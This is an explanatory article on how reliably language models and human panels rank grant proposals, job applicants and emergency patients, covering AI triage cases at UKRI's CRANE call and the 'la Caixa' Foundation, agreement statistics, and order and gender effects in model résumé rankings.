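# How reliable are language models at ranking applicants, patients and proposals?

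## Where do language models rank people, and what would make such a ranking reliable?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. Organisations now use these models to judge documents as well as to write them, and some of that judging involves ranking. An employer with 300 applicants for a post has to rank people, and so does an emergency department with a full waiting room. A research funder that can pay for one proposal in twenty has to rank proposals. A cut-off in the ranking separates those selected from those not selected.

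A model can read in an hour what takes a panel weeks. Before anyone acts on its ranking, they need to know whether the ranking is reliable, meaning that it stays the same when irrelevant things change: the order of the files in the prompt, the length and polish of a file, the number of people in the list, or when someone runs the procedure. The obvious standard of comparison is human panels, which disagree a good deal among themselves.

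### Two cases from research funding

Funders have a practical reason to try ranking proposals with language models, because they are receiving more applications. *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), reports that applications across 12 funders rose 57% between the launch of ChatGPT and late 2025. Salmon (2026), in *The challenges of grant assessment reform*, says tighter budgets also contribute in the UK, where researchers are under more pressure and competing for fewer opportunities.

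On 25 September 2026, news broke that an AI tool had removed half of the proposals in a cybersecurity funding call before any person read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). UKRI is UK Research and Innovation, the public body that distributes most government research money in the UK. The call belonged to CRANE, the Cyber Security Research and Networking Environment. Greenberg's *UKRI Launches Cybersecurity Network to Improve UK Resiliency* describes CRANE as an academic network that the University of Oxford leads with £6 million from one of UKRI's councils. The call was almost certainly CRANE's main one of the year, which offered up to £50,000 a project from a total of about £580,000. That call closed on 31 July, and applicants expected an answer by 11 September.

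In its call document, CRANE (2026) told applicants that it "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that members of the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. It did not name a model or supplier, or mention that a tool might reject a proposal on its own. The press called the tool AI "triage", a first sort that decides which proposals go forward. The panel did literally make the final ranking decisions, but only for the half of the proposals that the tool had not already rejected.

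UKRI's general policy was more cautious. Earlier in September it had announced eight changes to grant assessment, and its chief executive, Ian Chapman, promised a system "keeping expert human judgement at the heart of every decision". For AI-assisted assessment, UKRI planned to start with a retrospective trial comparing a model's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people had made. CRANE changed course within two weeks of the first report. Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) records its commitment to redo the review and reassess every application, including those that had passed. Reassessing them all is right because money for a call is limited, so a reinstated proposal may displace one that had passed.

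The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona has screened biomedical proposals with AI for longer and with a human check. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, which excerpts a report in *Nature*, gives the figures for the 2025 round. The system flagged 122 of 714 applications as having a low chance of success. Two human readers reviewed these and reinstated 46, and the foundation rejected the other 76. Specialists then reviewed the remaining 638 proposals, and 34 won funding.

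The foundation describes its method in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024). The system runs the full text of each proposal through three separate classifiers, all small language models of the BERT family pre-trained on biomedical writing. The foundation's contractors trained them further on proposals from earlier rounds and the scores reviewers had given them. Each classifier places a proposal in one of three classes. In the 2023 round, on a scale from 1 to 8, the bottom class meant a predicted score below 5.54 and the top class a score above 6.19. The system flags a proposal only if all three classifiers independently place it in the bottom class. Two people who have sat on earlier selection committees then review the flagged proposal, and if either has a reasonable doubt, it goes on to full review.

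The classifiers have no written criteria and rely on a new proposal's statistical resemblance to old ones whose scores they were trained on. They therefore need an archive, and the foundation found it could not extend the method to its innovation programme, where past proposals were too few and too unlike one another in structure. A prompted chatbot needs no archive because the user writes the criteria into the prompt, which makes it attractive for a new call. But it generates its verdict as text, and the verdict can change with the wording of the prompt, with the other files in it and from one run to the next. A trained classifier that processes one file at a time and returns a class avoids most of this variation. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues list as a requirement that the same proposal, presented a second time, should produce the same output.

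In ordinary operation, the foundation cannot tell how often its system turns away a good proposal, because nobody reviews the rejected ones. It could check in 2022, when it ran the classifiers in the background while all 546 proposals went through the usual human review. The classifiers unanimously flagged 116 proposals. Human readers rescued 30 of them, none of which reached the interview stage. One flagged proposal that both readers had agreed to discard went on to win a grant. Its subject was unlike those that normally succeed in the programme, and the reviewers had been divided over it. In 2023, the first live round, the readers rescued 35 of 98 flagged proposals; one reached the interviews and none won funding. So the high rate of rescue, more than a third in 2023 and again in 2025, mostly reflects a generous rule for the readers. They did not catch the one flagged proposal known to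 have deserved funding, and they had pointed out that knowing a proposal is flagged makes it easier to agree with the flag.

Other UK projects are testing general-purpose models in the same role. The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes a trial of four uses of AI in grant review, including screening out weak proposals and acting as a third reviewer. The University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?* describes a project on how well model scores predict peer reviewers' scores, and what would happen if funders added model scores to the review process.

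### Hiring and emergency care

In a much-cited hiring trial, reported in *OpenAI's GPT Is a Recruiter's Dream Tool* (2024), Bloomberg journalists Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 eight equally qualified résumés. They attached names typical of different demographic groups, asked the model to rank the résumés for a job, and repeated this 1,000 times. Names from some groups came first more often than names from others. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the result is a poor guide to how a current model would rank the same résumés. The design is still good, because when candidates are equally qualified, any preference that persists across repeated rankings is an error.

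The health care example is more favorable to language models. Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024), in *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity*, gave GPT-4 records of past emergency department visits at a San Francisco hospital system, two patients at a time, and asked it to pick the more urgent one. Across 10,000 pairs, its pick agreed with the triage levels that staff had assigned in 89%. No patient's care depended on the answers. The researchers used only pairs in which staff had given the two patients different levels, which excludes the close calls that are hardest to order.

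### Three ways to get a ranking from a model

These trials differ in how they question the model, and the difference matters for everything that can go wrong.

In *scoring one at a time*, the model sees and scores each file on its own, and sorting the scores produces the ranking. Yusuf (2026) used this method in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, with 2,267 UK applications and six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of them scored the applications under ten varied prompts, and Yusuf averaged the scores and turned them into ranks. Because the model never sees the list, the list's order cannot influence a score. The weakness is that the scores are coarse, so files often tie. If a model gives 100 files whole marks from 1 to 8, at least 13 files must share a mark, and the cut-off may well fall within such a tie.

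In *head-to-head comparison*, as in the emergency department study, the model is given two files and picks one. Combining many such picks into a single ranking takes some care because they can contradict one another. In *whole-list ranking*, which Bloomberg used in its test with eight résumés, the model is given all the files in one prompt and returns them in order or picks the best. This method costs the least to run but is the hardest for the model, which has to consider every file at once.

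Comparing every pair among 100 files takes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 calls to the model, or 9,900 if each pair appears in both orders to cancel any preference for the file that comes first. A sorting routine takes fewer because it can skip pairs whose order follows from earlier answers. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and then merges them, needs at most 573 comparisons for 100 files, but it assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A would beat C. The last column below assumes files of 4,000 words, the limit CRANE set for its largest proposals.

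| Procedure for 100 files | Model calls | Words the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| One score per file | 100 | 400,000 |
| Ten scores per file, averaged | 1,000 | 4 million |
| Every pair, one order | 4,950 | 39.6 million |
| Every pair, both orders | 9,900 | 79.2 million |
| Merge sort on head-to-head picks | at most 573 | at most 4.6 million |
| Whole list, once | 1 | 400,000 |
| Whole list, in 20 shuffled orders | 20 | 8 million |

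One complete execution of any of these procedures on a fixed set of files is a *run*. Two runs can differ even if nobody touches the files or the prompt, and the main reason is a setting called *temperature*. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a number *z* for every possible next token. The software turns those numbers into probabilities and draws a token at random:

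p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose a model is about to write a mark, only "6" and "7" are in play, and the number for "6" is larger by 1. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "6" in 73% of runs. At 0.5 that rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. As the temperature approaches 0 the likelier token wins every time.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes all or nearly all of the randomness in choosing a score, though small numerical differences inside the computer can still tip a close choice. The model's uncertainty remains, but repeated runs no longer reveal it. A model will write "6" in every run whether it gives that score a probability of 51% or 99%, so the user cannot tell the two cases apart. Changing the order of the files or rephrasing the prompt can also shift the underlying probabilities and turn a steady "6" into a steady "7".

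### Stable and wrong

*Validity* is how far a ranking reflects the quality or need it is meant to measure. A ranking can be completely reliable without being valid. For example, suppose a funder ranks proposals alphabetically by title. The order stays the same if the funder shuffles the proposals first or repeats the ranking the next day, or if applicants pad their proposals or polish the prose. Adding 200 more proposals doesn't change the relative order of the original ones. The ranking passes all these tests of reliability, but it has nothing to do with merit.

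A model can rank people consistently for bad reasons, such as favouring certain names or titles. The "la Caixa" classifiers give the same answer each time, but Carbonell Cortés and colleagues warn that they may flag a good proposal because it is unusual. Running the classifiers again would not reveal this fault, which the foundation found by comparing the flags with the decisions of a full human review.

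Low reliability limits how valid a ranking can be. Each score can be modeled as a stable part plus a random error that is new in every run. If the scores from two runs correlate at 0.49, the stable part accounts for 49% of the variation, and a single run's correlation with true merit can be at most the square root of 0.49, or 0.7. It reaches 0.7 only if the stable part reflects merit and nothing else. Reliability should be tested first because it sets this limit and the test requires only a second run, with no agreed truth about who deserved to win.

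### Measuring agreement

Three statistics do most of the work in this field.

*Rank correlation* measures agreement between two rankings, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Suppose a panel ranks five applicants A, B, C, D, E and a model ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Spearman's rho starts from the difference *d* between the two ranks of each person. Here those are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the squares add up to 4, and with *n* = 5

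rho = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Kendall's tau counts pairs instead. The two rankings agree on eight of the ten possible pairs and disagree on two (A with B, and D with E), so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Rho and tau differ even though they describe the same two lists, so one study's rho should never be compared with another's tau. Neither measure shows who gets chosen. Here the panel and the model would pick the same people if there were two places, but different people if there were only one.

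The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people scored, as opposed to differences between raters or runs. Suppose a model scores three applicants 4, 6 and 8 in one run and 6, 8 and 10 in the next. The applicants' averages are 5, 7 and 9, with a variance of 4, and the run averages are 6 and 8, with a variance of 2. Nothing else varies, so the ICC is 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.67. The rank correlation between the two runs is 1, because every score rose by two marks and the order stayed the same. Another version of the ICC, which measures consistency instead of absolute agreement, ignores this shift and also gives 1. The right version depends on the use. The shift is harmless if all applicants are scored in the same run, but it affects who is rejected if half are scored in each run or if the cut-off is a fixed mark, such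 as the 5.54 in Barcelona.

*Weighted kappa* suits ordered categories such as triage levels. It corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, most often by squaring the distance between the levels:

kappa = 1 − (average squared distance observed) / (average squared distance expected by chance)

The chance average comes from pairing every level one rater gave with every level the other gave. Suppose a nurse assigns four patients the levels 1, 2, 2 and 3, with 1 the most urgent, and a model assigns 1, 2, 3 and 3. They differ on one patient by one level, so the observed average squared difference is 0.25. The chance average is 1.25, and kappa is 0.8. If the model instead assigns 3, 2, 2 and 3, it still agrees with the nurse on three of the four patients, but it puts the most urgent patient in the least urgent group. The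 observed and chance averages are then both 1, and kappa is 0. The rate of exact agreement is 75% in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the small error from the large one.

### From a correlation to people

Someone waiting for a decision cares less about a correlation of 0.38 than about whether a second, equally legitimate ranking would have given them the same result. For a cut in the middle of the list, as in the CRANE call, we can calculate the chance of the same result exactly if we assume that the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*.

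Set the average score to zero on both sides, so that the top half means a positive score. Any two such scores can be built from two independent normal scores, and a plot of independent normal scores is a round cloud of points with no preferred direction. In that cloud the people with a positive first score fill a half-circle, as do those with a positive second score. The higher the correlation, the more the half-circles overlap. The overlap is a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), out of a full turn of 2π. Dividing by the half of the people who are in the first top half gives

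share of one top half that is also in the other = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The expected overlap between two reviewers' top halves rises from 50% when their rankings are uncorrelated to 100% when the correlation is 1. Yusuf reports that pairs of human reviewers of the same UK proposals agreed with a mean rank correlation of 0.24, and pairs of panel members with 0.38. The formula gives overlaps of 58% and 62% for these correlations. At 58%, if 50 out of 100 proposals go forward, a second reviewer would keep 29 of the first reviewer's 50 and replace the other 21. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the overlap is 86%, and seven of the 50 change.

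Real marks are coarse and often tied, so these figures are approximations. Yusuf's correlations are Spearman's rho, while the formula uses the correlation between the underlying scores. Converting one into the other changes the results by less than one percentage point. Under the same assumption, the formula, 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, also gives the chance that the two rankings put two randomly chosen people in the same order. At a correlation of 0.24, two reviewers would disagree on which of two proposals is better about 42 times in 100.

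Overlap is lower when fewer are selected. The simple formula no longer applies, but the same normal model gives the figures numerically.

| Correlation | Shared, top half selected | Shared, top tenth selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.24 | 58% | 19% |
| 0.38 | 62% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 69% |

The 2025 "la Caixa" round was even more competitive, with 34 grants for 714 applications. If two assessors whose agreement was 0.38 each chose 34 winners from a pool of that size, they would pick about six of the same applications.

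## How consistent are human panels?

The most direct way to test a panel is to give the same files to a second panel and compare the two selections. Funders rarely pay for this, but the machine learning conference NeurIPS has done it twice.

### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the NeurIPS chairs sent about a tenth of the conference's 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101, so they disagreed on 43, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

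The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares two committees' decisions on 882 papers. The reviewers did not know that a second committee was reading the same papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with the 35% expected if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate.

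When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time, but when one rejected a paper, the other accepted it only 15% of the time. This difference is weak evidence that reviewers recognise bad papers more easily than good ones, because much of it comes from the low acceptance rate. The committees accepted 22.7% of papers, so a committee choosing at random would have agreed with about 77% of the other's rejections and 23% of its acceptances. The real committees agreed with 85% and 49%. The overall share of applications judged fundable may also explain part of a similar gap in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, where pairs of grant reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable for 81–82% of the weaker applications and only 33–35% of the top ones.

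The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.59 in 2021. Given that correlation and the acceptance rate, the normal model used earlier for overlap between rankings predicts that the committees would share 51% of their accepted papers. They shared 49%, so the model is a fair guide to real committees. It also correctly predicts less overlap when fewer papers are selected. For talks and "spotlights", the conference's two higher honours, one committee picked 29 papers and the other 25, with only three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that these picks also depend on factors such as how broadly a paper would appeal.

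### From one judge to a panel

A NeurIPS committee's score for a paper is an average over several reviewers, and an average is steadier than any one reviewer's score. Suppose *k* judges score the same files and any two of them correlate at *r*. Then a share *r* of the variation in one judge's scores comes from differences between files that all the judges pick up, and the remaining 1 − r is that judge's own error. Averaging leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the errors by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore

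r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The Spearman–Brown formula gives a panel's reliability, the correlation to expect between its average scores and those of a second panel of the same size. If judges' scores correlate at 0.25, three judges have a reliability of 0.75/1.5 = 0.50 and ten have 2.5/3.25 = 0.77. Each additional judge helps less than the one before, and reaching 0.90 would take 27 judges.

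A claim that a model is "as reliable as people" therefore means little unless we know how many people. A procedure with a reliability of 0.50 is far better than one of these judges, equal to a panel of three, and clearly worse than a panel of ten.

The formula can also estimate a single reviewer's reliability from the reliability of a panel's average. In 2021, the NeurIPS committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before the reviewers discussed the papers. Nearly every paper had at least three reviews, so the reliability of a single reviewer was at most about 0.31.

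Reviewers of grant proposals are, if anything, less consistent. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The intraclass correlation for a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders. For the average of all the reviews an application received, typically 3.5 to 4.7 reviews, it was 0.50 to 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application. In the data Yusuf used, the mean correlation between pairs of UK reviewers was 0.24, which is within the Norwegian range for a single review.

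Reviewers disagreed mostly about particular applications, rather than because some were harsher than others in general. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that adjusting every score for its reviewer's general severity would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%, so training reviewers to use the scale in the same way would help only a little. Specialists in an application's field disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers did.

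### Why one study found no agreement at all

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reports the lowest agreement in this field. Forty-three reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), following the agency's procedure, and showed no agreement on quality. The estimated reliability of one reviewer was zero (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.14).

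Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, object that all 25 projects had eventually won funding. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between files, so it falls when the files are nearly equal in quality, even if the reviewers are just as careful. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications covering the full range, Erosheva and colleagues found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the top-scoring applications, up to about 70% of the total, the estimate fell to zero.

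One of the Norwegian funders shows the same effect. Reviewers for the Foundation Dam differed by fewer points than reviewers at the other three funders, but their reliability was the lowest because the foundation's scores were the most closely bunched. Reviewers can also agree closely in points when most of the proposals are strong. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found high agreement among reviewers for a European fellowship programme and suggested that the quality of the proposals was part of the reason.

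The objection is sound but probably does not explain the whole result. Erosheva and colleagues selected the top applications using the same scores whose reliability they then measured, which exaggerates the fall in reliability. NIH had used different reviewers to choose Pier's applications. Suppose a panel with a reliability of 0.61 selects the top 18% of applications, roughly the share that Erosheva and colleagues give for Pier's sample. Under the normal model, the reliability of one new reviewer would fall from 0.34 to about 0.21, which is a large drop but still above Pier's upper limit of 0.14.

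A larger experiment also found low reliability. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) recruited 412 scientists to review 48 NIH proposals, half of which had failed at their first attempt. Each proposal received about 26 reviews. Three reviewers together had a reliability of 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for one reviewer, and it would take twelve to reach 0.5.

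Forscher and colleagues replaced the applicants' names with invented ones. Reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, which they could judge partly by counting past grants and publications. In real grant reviews, reviewers may agree more because they also know the applicant's reputation, though it isn't clear that this kind of agreement is desirable. Reviewers may also take less care when no money is at stake.

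A fair test compares a model with people on the same pool of files. A human figure of 0.34 from a full range of applications is too demanding a standard for a model that ranks only a shortlist, and a figure near zero from a shortlist is too easy for one that ranks the full range.

### When judges talk to one another

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that the judges' errors are independent, so one reviewer overrating a proposal doesn't make the others more likely to overrate it. Discussion can break this assumption, because a persuasive member may sway the whole panel in the same direction.

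Suppose again that independent judges correlate at 0.25, so that three have a reliability of 0.50. They then meet, and the discussion turns some of their separate errors into a shared one that makes up 30% of the variation in each judge's scores. Scores within the panel now correlate at 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55. Putting 0.55 into the formula gives a reliability of 0.79, as if the meeting had greatly improved matters. But averaging cannot remove an error that all three judges share. The correlation with a second panel that held its own discussion is only

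0.25 / (0.25 + 0.30 + 0.45/3) = 0.36.

For *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues convened four mock NIH panels, with 42 experienced reviewers in all, to judge applications from one pool of 25. On each panel, three reviewers scored each application in advance, and the panel then discussed the better-scoring half. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Agreement within panels rose from 0.09 before the meeting to 0.67 in the final scores, while agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05.

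Three panels gave one application, under the pseudonym Abel, final scores of 20, 29 and 50 on a scale from 10 (best) to 90 (worst). The fourth panel did not discuss it, because its preliminary scores in that panel were too weak.

Agreement clearly rose within panels, but it is less certain that it fell between them. Only 12 applications were discussed by at least two panels. Applications needed good preliminary scores to be discussed, so their scores from different panels were bound to start close together and were likely to spread somewhat afterwards, whatever the reviewers said. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between committees barely changed, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it. Pier and colleagues also cite a Finnish trial in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications and discussion did not improve reliability. These results suggest that discussion makes members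 of a panel agree with each other but does not make another panel much more likely to reach the same decision.

The 2014 NeurIPS scores may contain the same kind of shared error. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that half of the variation in a reviewer's scores, after adjusting for differences in severity, was common to all reviewers of the paper. They treated this 0.50 as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees, but the second figure is for averages of at least three reviewers rather than for single reviewers. If the errors were independent, the formula would give 0.75 for three reviewers. Errors shared within a committee, for example from discussing the paper, could explain the difference.

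### A panel against the applicants themselves

*Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation* describes how the foundation, a private research funder in Germany, reviewed the 2024 round of its humanities and social sciences call "Open Up" with both a traditional panel and *distributed peer review*, in which applicants review one another's proposals. The foundation committed in advance to funding the choices of both. The call drew around 140 proposals, according to RoRI's *Researchers optimistic about Distributed Peer Review* (2024). Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (2025) reports "some overlap" between the two selections.

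The trial is more informative about the stability of the new method. Stafford, one of the trial's evaluators, says in the commentary *Distributed Peer Review* that repeating the process would very probably produce different winners, because different applicants would review each proposal. He adds that no number of extra reviewers would have produced a stable ranking. Taken literally, this would mean that the reviewers' scores did not correlate at all, because with any positive correlation, the reliability given by the Spearman–Brown formula approaches 1 as reviewers are added. But a weak correlation would have nearly the same practical effect. At a correlation of 0.05, for example, each proposal would need 57 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.75, and the applicants in this trial reviewed only four or five proposals each.

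Stafford suspects that reviewers applied different standards, with some caring most about methods and others about impact. Averaging many such reviewers' scores gives a stable result, but that result depends on the mix of standards in the group, so a group with a different mix could produce a different ranking.

### Nurses and physicians

Triage is much more consistent. In the Emergency Severity Index, which is widely used in the United States, staff assign each patient one of five levels based on how urgent the patient's condition is and how many tests and treatments the patient is likely to need. *Reliability of the Emergency Severity Index* (Mirhaghi, Heydari and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis of 19 studies, found a pooled agreement of 0.79.

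Studies of other five-level scales give similar figures. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026), two senior nurses in Hong Kong independently classified 236 patients from their triage notes, with a weighted kappa of 0.89. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compared Korean nurses' decisions with a consensus of emergency physicians on 50 patients in the three least urgent levels. The nurses and physicians agreed on 46 patients, for a kappa of 0.79, though the small sample gives a wide confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.99. In all four disagreements, the nurse judged the patient less urgent than the physicians did.

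High agreement on triage is not surprising, because triage scales come with detailed rules and patients range from those near death to those with trivial complaints. The task was also somewhat easier in the studies than it is in practice. The Hong Kong nurses read identical notes, whereas two nurses at the bedside might ask different questions and hear different answers. The researchers also included extra patients from the rarer triage levels, which widens the range and tends to raise kappa.

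In an emergency department, one nurse usually assigns the triage level, so the right standard for a model is the reliability of a single nurse. This is a demanding standard, harder to meet than the 0.61 reliability of a three-person grant panel.

### Interviewers

For hiring, the best evidence concerns interviews. Conway, Jako and Goodman (1995), in *A Meta-Analysis of Interrater and Internal Consistency Reliability of Selection Interviews*, combined 111 estimates of agreement between interviewers. Agreement averaged 0.77 when interviewers sat in the same interview and 0.53 when they interviewed the applicant separately. It was lower in separate interviews because the applicant's answers could also differ.

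In a structured interview, interviewers ask every applicant the same questions and score the answers on a fixed scale. Conway and colleagues estimated that the limited reliability of interview ratings caps their correlation with job performance at 0.67 for highly structured interviews and 0.34 for unstructured ones.

Neither figure measures how far recruiters agree when they screen résumés, the task employers are most likely to give a model. Recruiters reading the same résumé all see identical evidence, as interviewers in a shared interview do, but they see much less of it. Before bringing in a model, an employer can measure this agreement by having two recruiters independently score the same hundred applications.

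### Order and fatigue

The same reviewer might also judge the same application differently on another day. Hesselberg and colleagues call this variation *occasion noise*. The reviewer might be tired, or might have just read an outstanding application that makes the next one look worse (a *contrast effect*).

These effects are hard to measure in real panels because the order is seldom random. NIH panels, for instance, discuss the applications with the best preliminary scores first, so later applications would get worse final scores even if reviewers didn't get tired.

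The same difficulty affects the most famous finding on fatigue. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) studied 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then recovered after a food break. *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, 2011) replied that prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last before a break, and that they succeed less often. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) showed by simulation that, because favourable rulings take longer, judges could produce much of the pattern by avoiding starting a long case just before a break.

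The psychological theory behind such findings, that effort uses up a limited supply of self-control, has also done poorly when tested. Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested it in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants and found an effect close to zero. People may still judge worse when tired, but the dramatic early results are not a reliable measure of how much worse.

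Evidence that one decision affects the next is stronger. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse asylum after granting it in the previous case. They think judges expect grants and refusals to alternate more often than they would by chance, though a contrast effect could produce much the same pattern. The effect is small, but it would change some outcomes near a cut-off.

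### The yardsticks

The figures below use different statistics, so small differences between rows mean little. A rough comparison between triage and grant review is still reasonable, because weighted kappa with squared distances behaves much like an intraclass correlation.

| Setting | Agreement | One judge or a panel? |
|---|---|---|
| NIH applications, full range of quality | 0.34 | One reviewer |
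| NIH applications, full range of quality | 0.61 | Average of three reviewers |
| Norwegian grant applications | 0.18–0.29 | One reviewer |
| Norwegian grant applications | 0.50–0.65 | Average of about 3.5 to 4.7 reviewers |
| 48 NIH proposals, experimental review | 0.2 | Average of three reviewers |
| 25 eventually funded NIH projects, experimental review | 0 (interval 0 to 0.14) | One reviewer |
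| NeurIPS papers, 2014 and 2021 | 0.55 and 0.59 | Committee average |
| NeurIPS papers, share of acceptances a second committee repeats | About 50% | Committee decision |
| Emergency patients, Emergency Severity Index | 0.79 | One nurse or physician |
| Emergency patients, Hong Kong scale | 0.89 | One senior nurse |
| Job applicants, same interview | 0.77 | One interviewer |
| Job applicants, separate interviews | 0.53 | One interviewer |

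## Does the order of the list change who is chosen?

Changing the order of the list often changes which candidate a language model chooses, though which position benefits depends on the model, the task and even the quality of the candidates. Order effects are hard to measure in people, because a reviewer who has read two applications cannot read them afresh in the other order. A language model starts each call with only the prompt, so an experimenter can easily put the same files in every possible order and count how often the choice changes.

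### Strong candidates gain from standing first, weak ones from standing later

In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) ran the most detailed test on résumés, using three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the résumés, which were for mechanical engineers, registered nurses, journalists and real estate agents, at four levels of quality called Best, Good, Mediocre and Weak. Every comparison was between résumés of the same level. To find close contests, the researchers kept only sets of three in which each résumé won in at least one order. They then added common American names, varied which name went with which résumé, and asked the models to choose the strongest candidate.

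Each model made 768 choices between two candidates of the same gender and 960 choices among three. The table shows how often the candidate in each position won at a temperature of 1. Every set appeared in every order, so a judge who ignored position would choose each position equally often, 50% of the time with two candidates and 33% with three, even if one résumé were far better than the others.

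| Model | Quality | Two candidates: first / second | Three candidates: first / middle / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Best | 100 / 0 | 90 / 9 / 1 |
| | Good | 23 / 77 | 8 / 86 / 6 |
| | Mediocre | 3 / 97 | 2 / 92 / 6 |
| | Weak | 0 / 100 | 3 / 82 / 15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Best | 63 / 37 | 52 / 20 / 28 |
| | Good | 11 / 89 | 29 / 47 / 24 |
| | Mediocre | 1 / 99 | 6 / 36 / 58 |
| | Weak | 0 / 100 | 2 / 24 / 74 |
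| Llama 3 8B | Best | 82 / 18 | 61 / 16 / 23 |
| | Good | 83 / 17 | 48 / 15 / 37 |
| | Mediocre | 8 / 92 | 9 / 38 / 52 |
| | Weak | 0 / 100 | 3 / 35 / 62 |

All three models shifted from favouring the first position to favouring later ones as the quality of the résumés fell. In pairs of Weak résumés, each model picked the second candidate in all 192 comparisons. The models switched at different quality levels. With Good résumés, GPT-4o-mini favoured the second candidate, while Llama still favoured the first.

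With three candidates, GPT-4o-mini picked the one in the middle of the list more than 80% of the time at every level of résumé quality except Best. Claude 3 Haiku favored the middle candidate only for Good résumés, and Llama tended not to pick the middle one when the candidates were stronger. Yin and colleagues know of no such preference in human judges.

The researchers suggest that a model may compare candidates with a typical one from its training data, and so rate the first candidate too high when the pool is above that standard and too low when the pool is below it. This is speculative, and they acknowledge that it does not explain the preference for the middle. Whatever the cause, an employer with a strong pool and an employer with a weak one could see opposite order effects from the same model and prompt.

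### Position and gender

In another 1,024 comparisons per model, each pair contained a man and a woman. The favoured position won 93% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 84% with Claude 3 Haiku and 86.5% with Llama. (The paper's main text gives 72.3% for Llama, but its appendix gives 86.5%, which matches the detailed results.) Women won about 56%, 59% and 61% of the time, respectively. Gender outweighed position only when Claude 3 Haiku compared Best résumés, where women won 71% of comparisons and the first position won 55%.

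A strong order effect can hide a gender effect. When position decides every comparison, each candidate wins in one order and loses in the other, so men and women win equally often, whatever the model's gender bias. This happened with GPT-4o-mini on the Weak résumés. On the Good résumés, where position mattered less, it picked a woman listed first 41% of the time and a man listed first only 6% of the time.

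The candidates' names also affected the choice, although the researchers had drawn them all from names common among white Americans. In three-candidate comparisons, an even spread would have given each name 32 wins, but Claude 3 Haiku picked Christopher Taylor 62 times and Andrew Harris nine times.

### A tie-break or a wrong choice?

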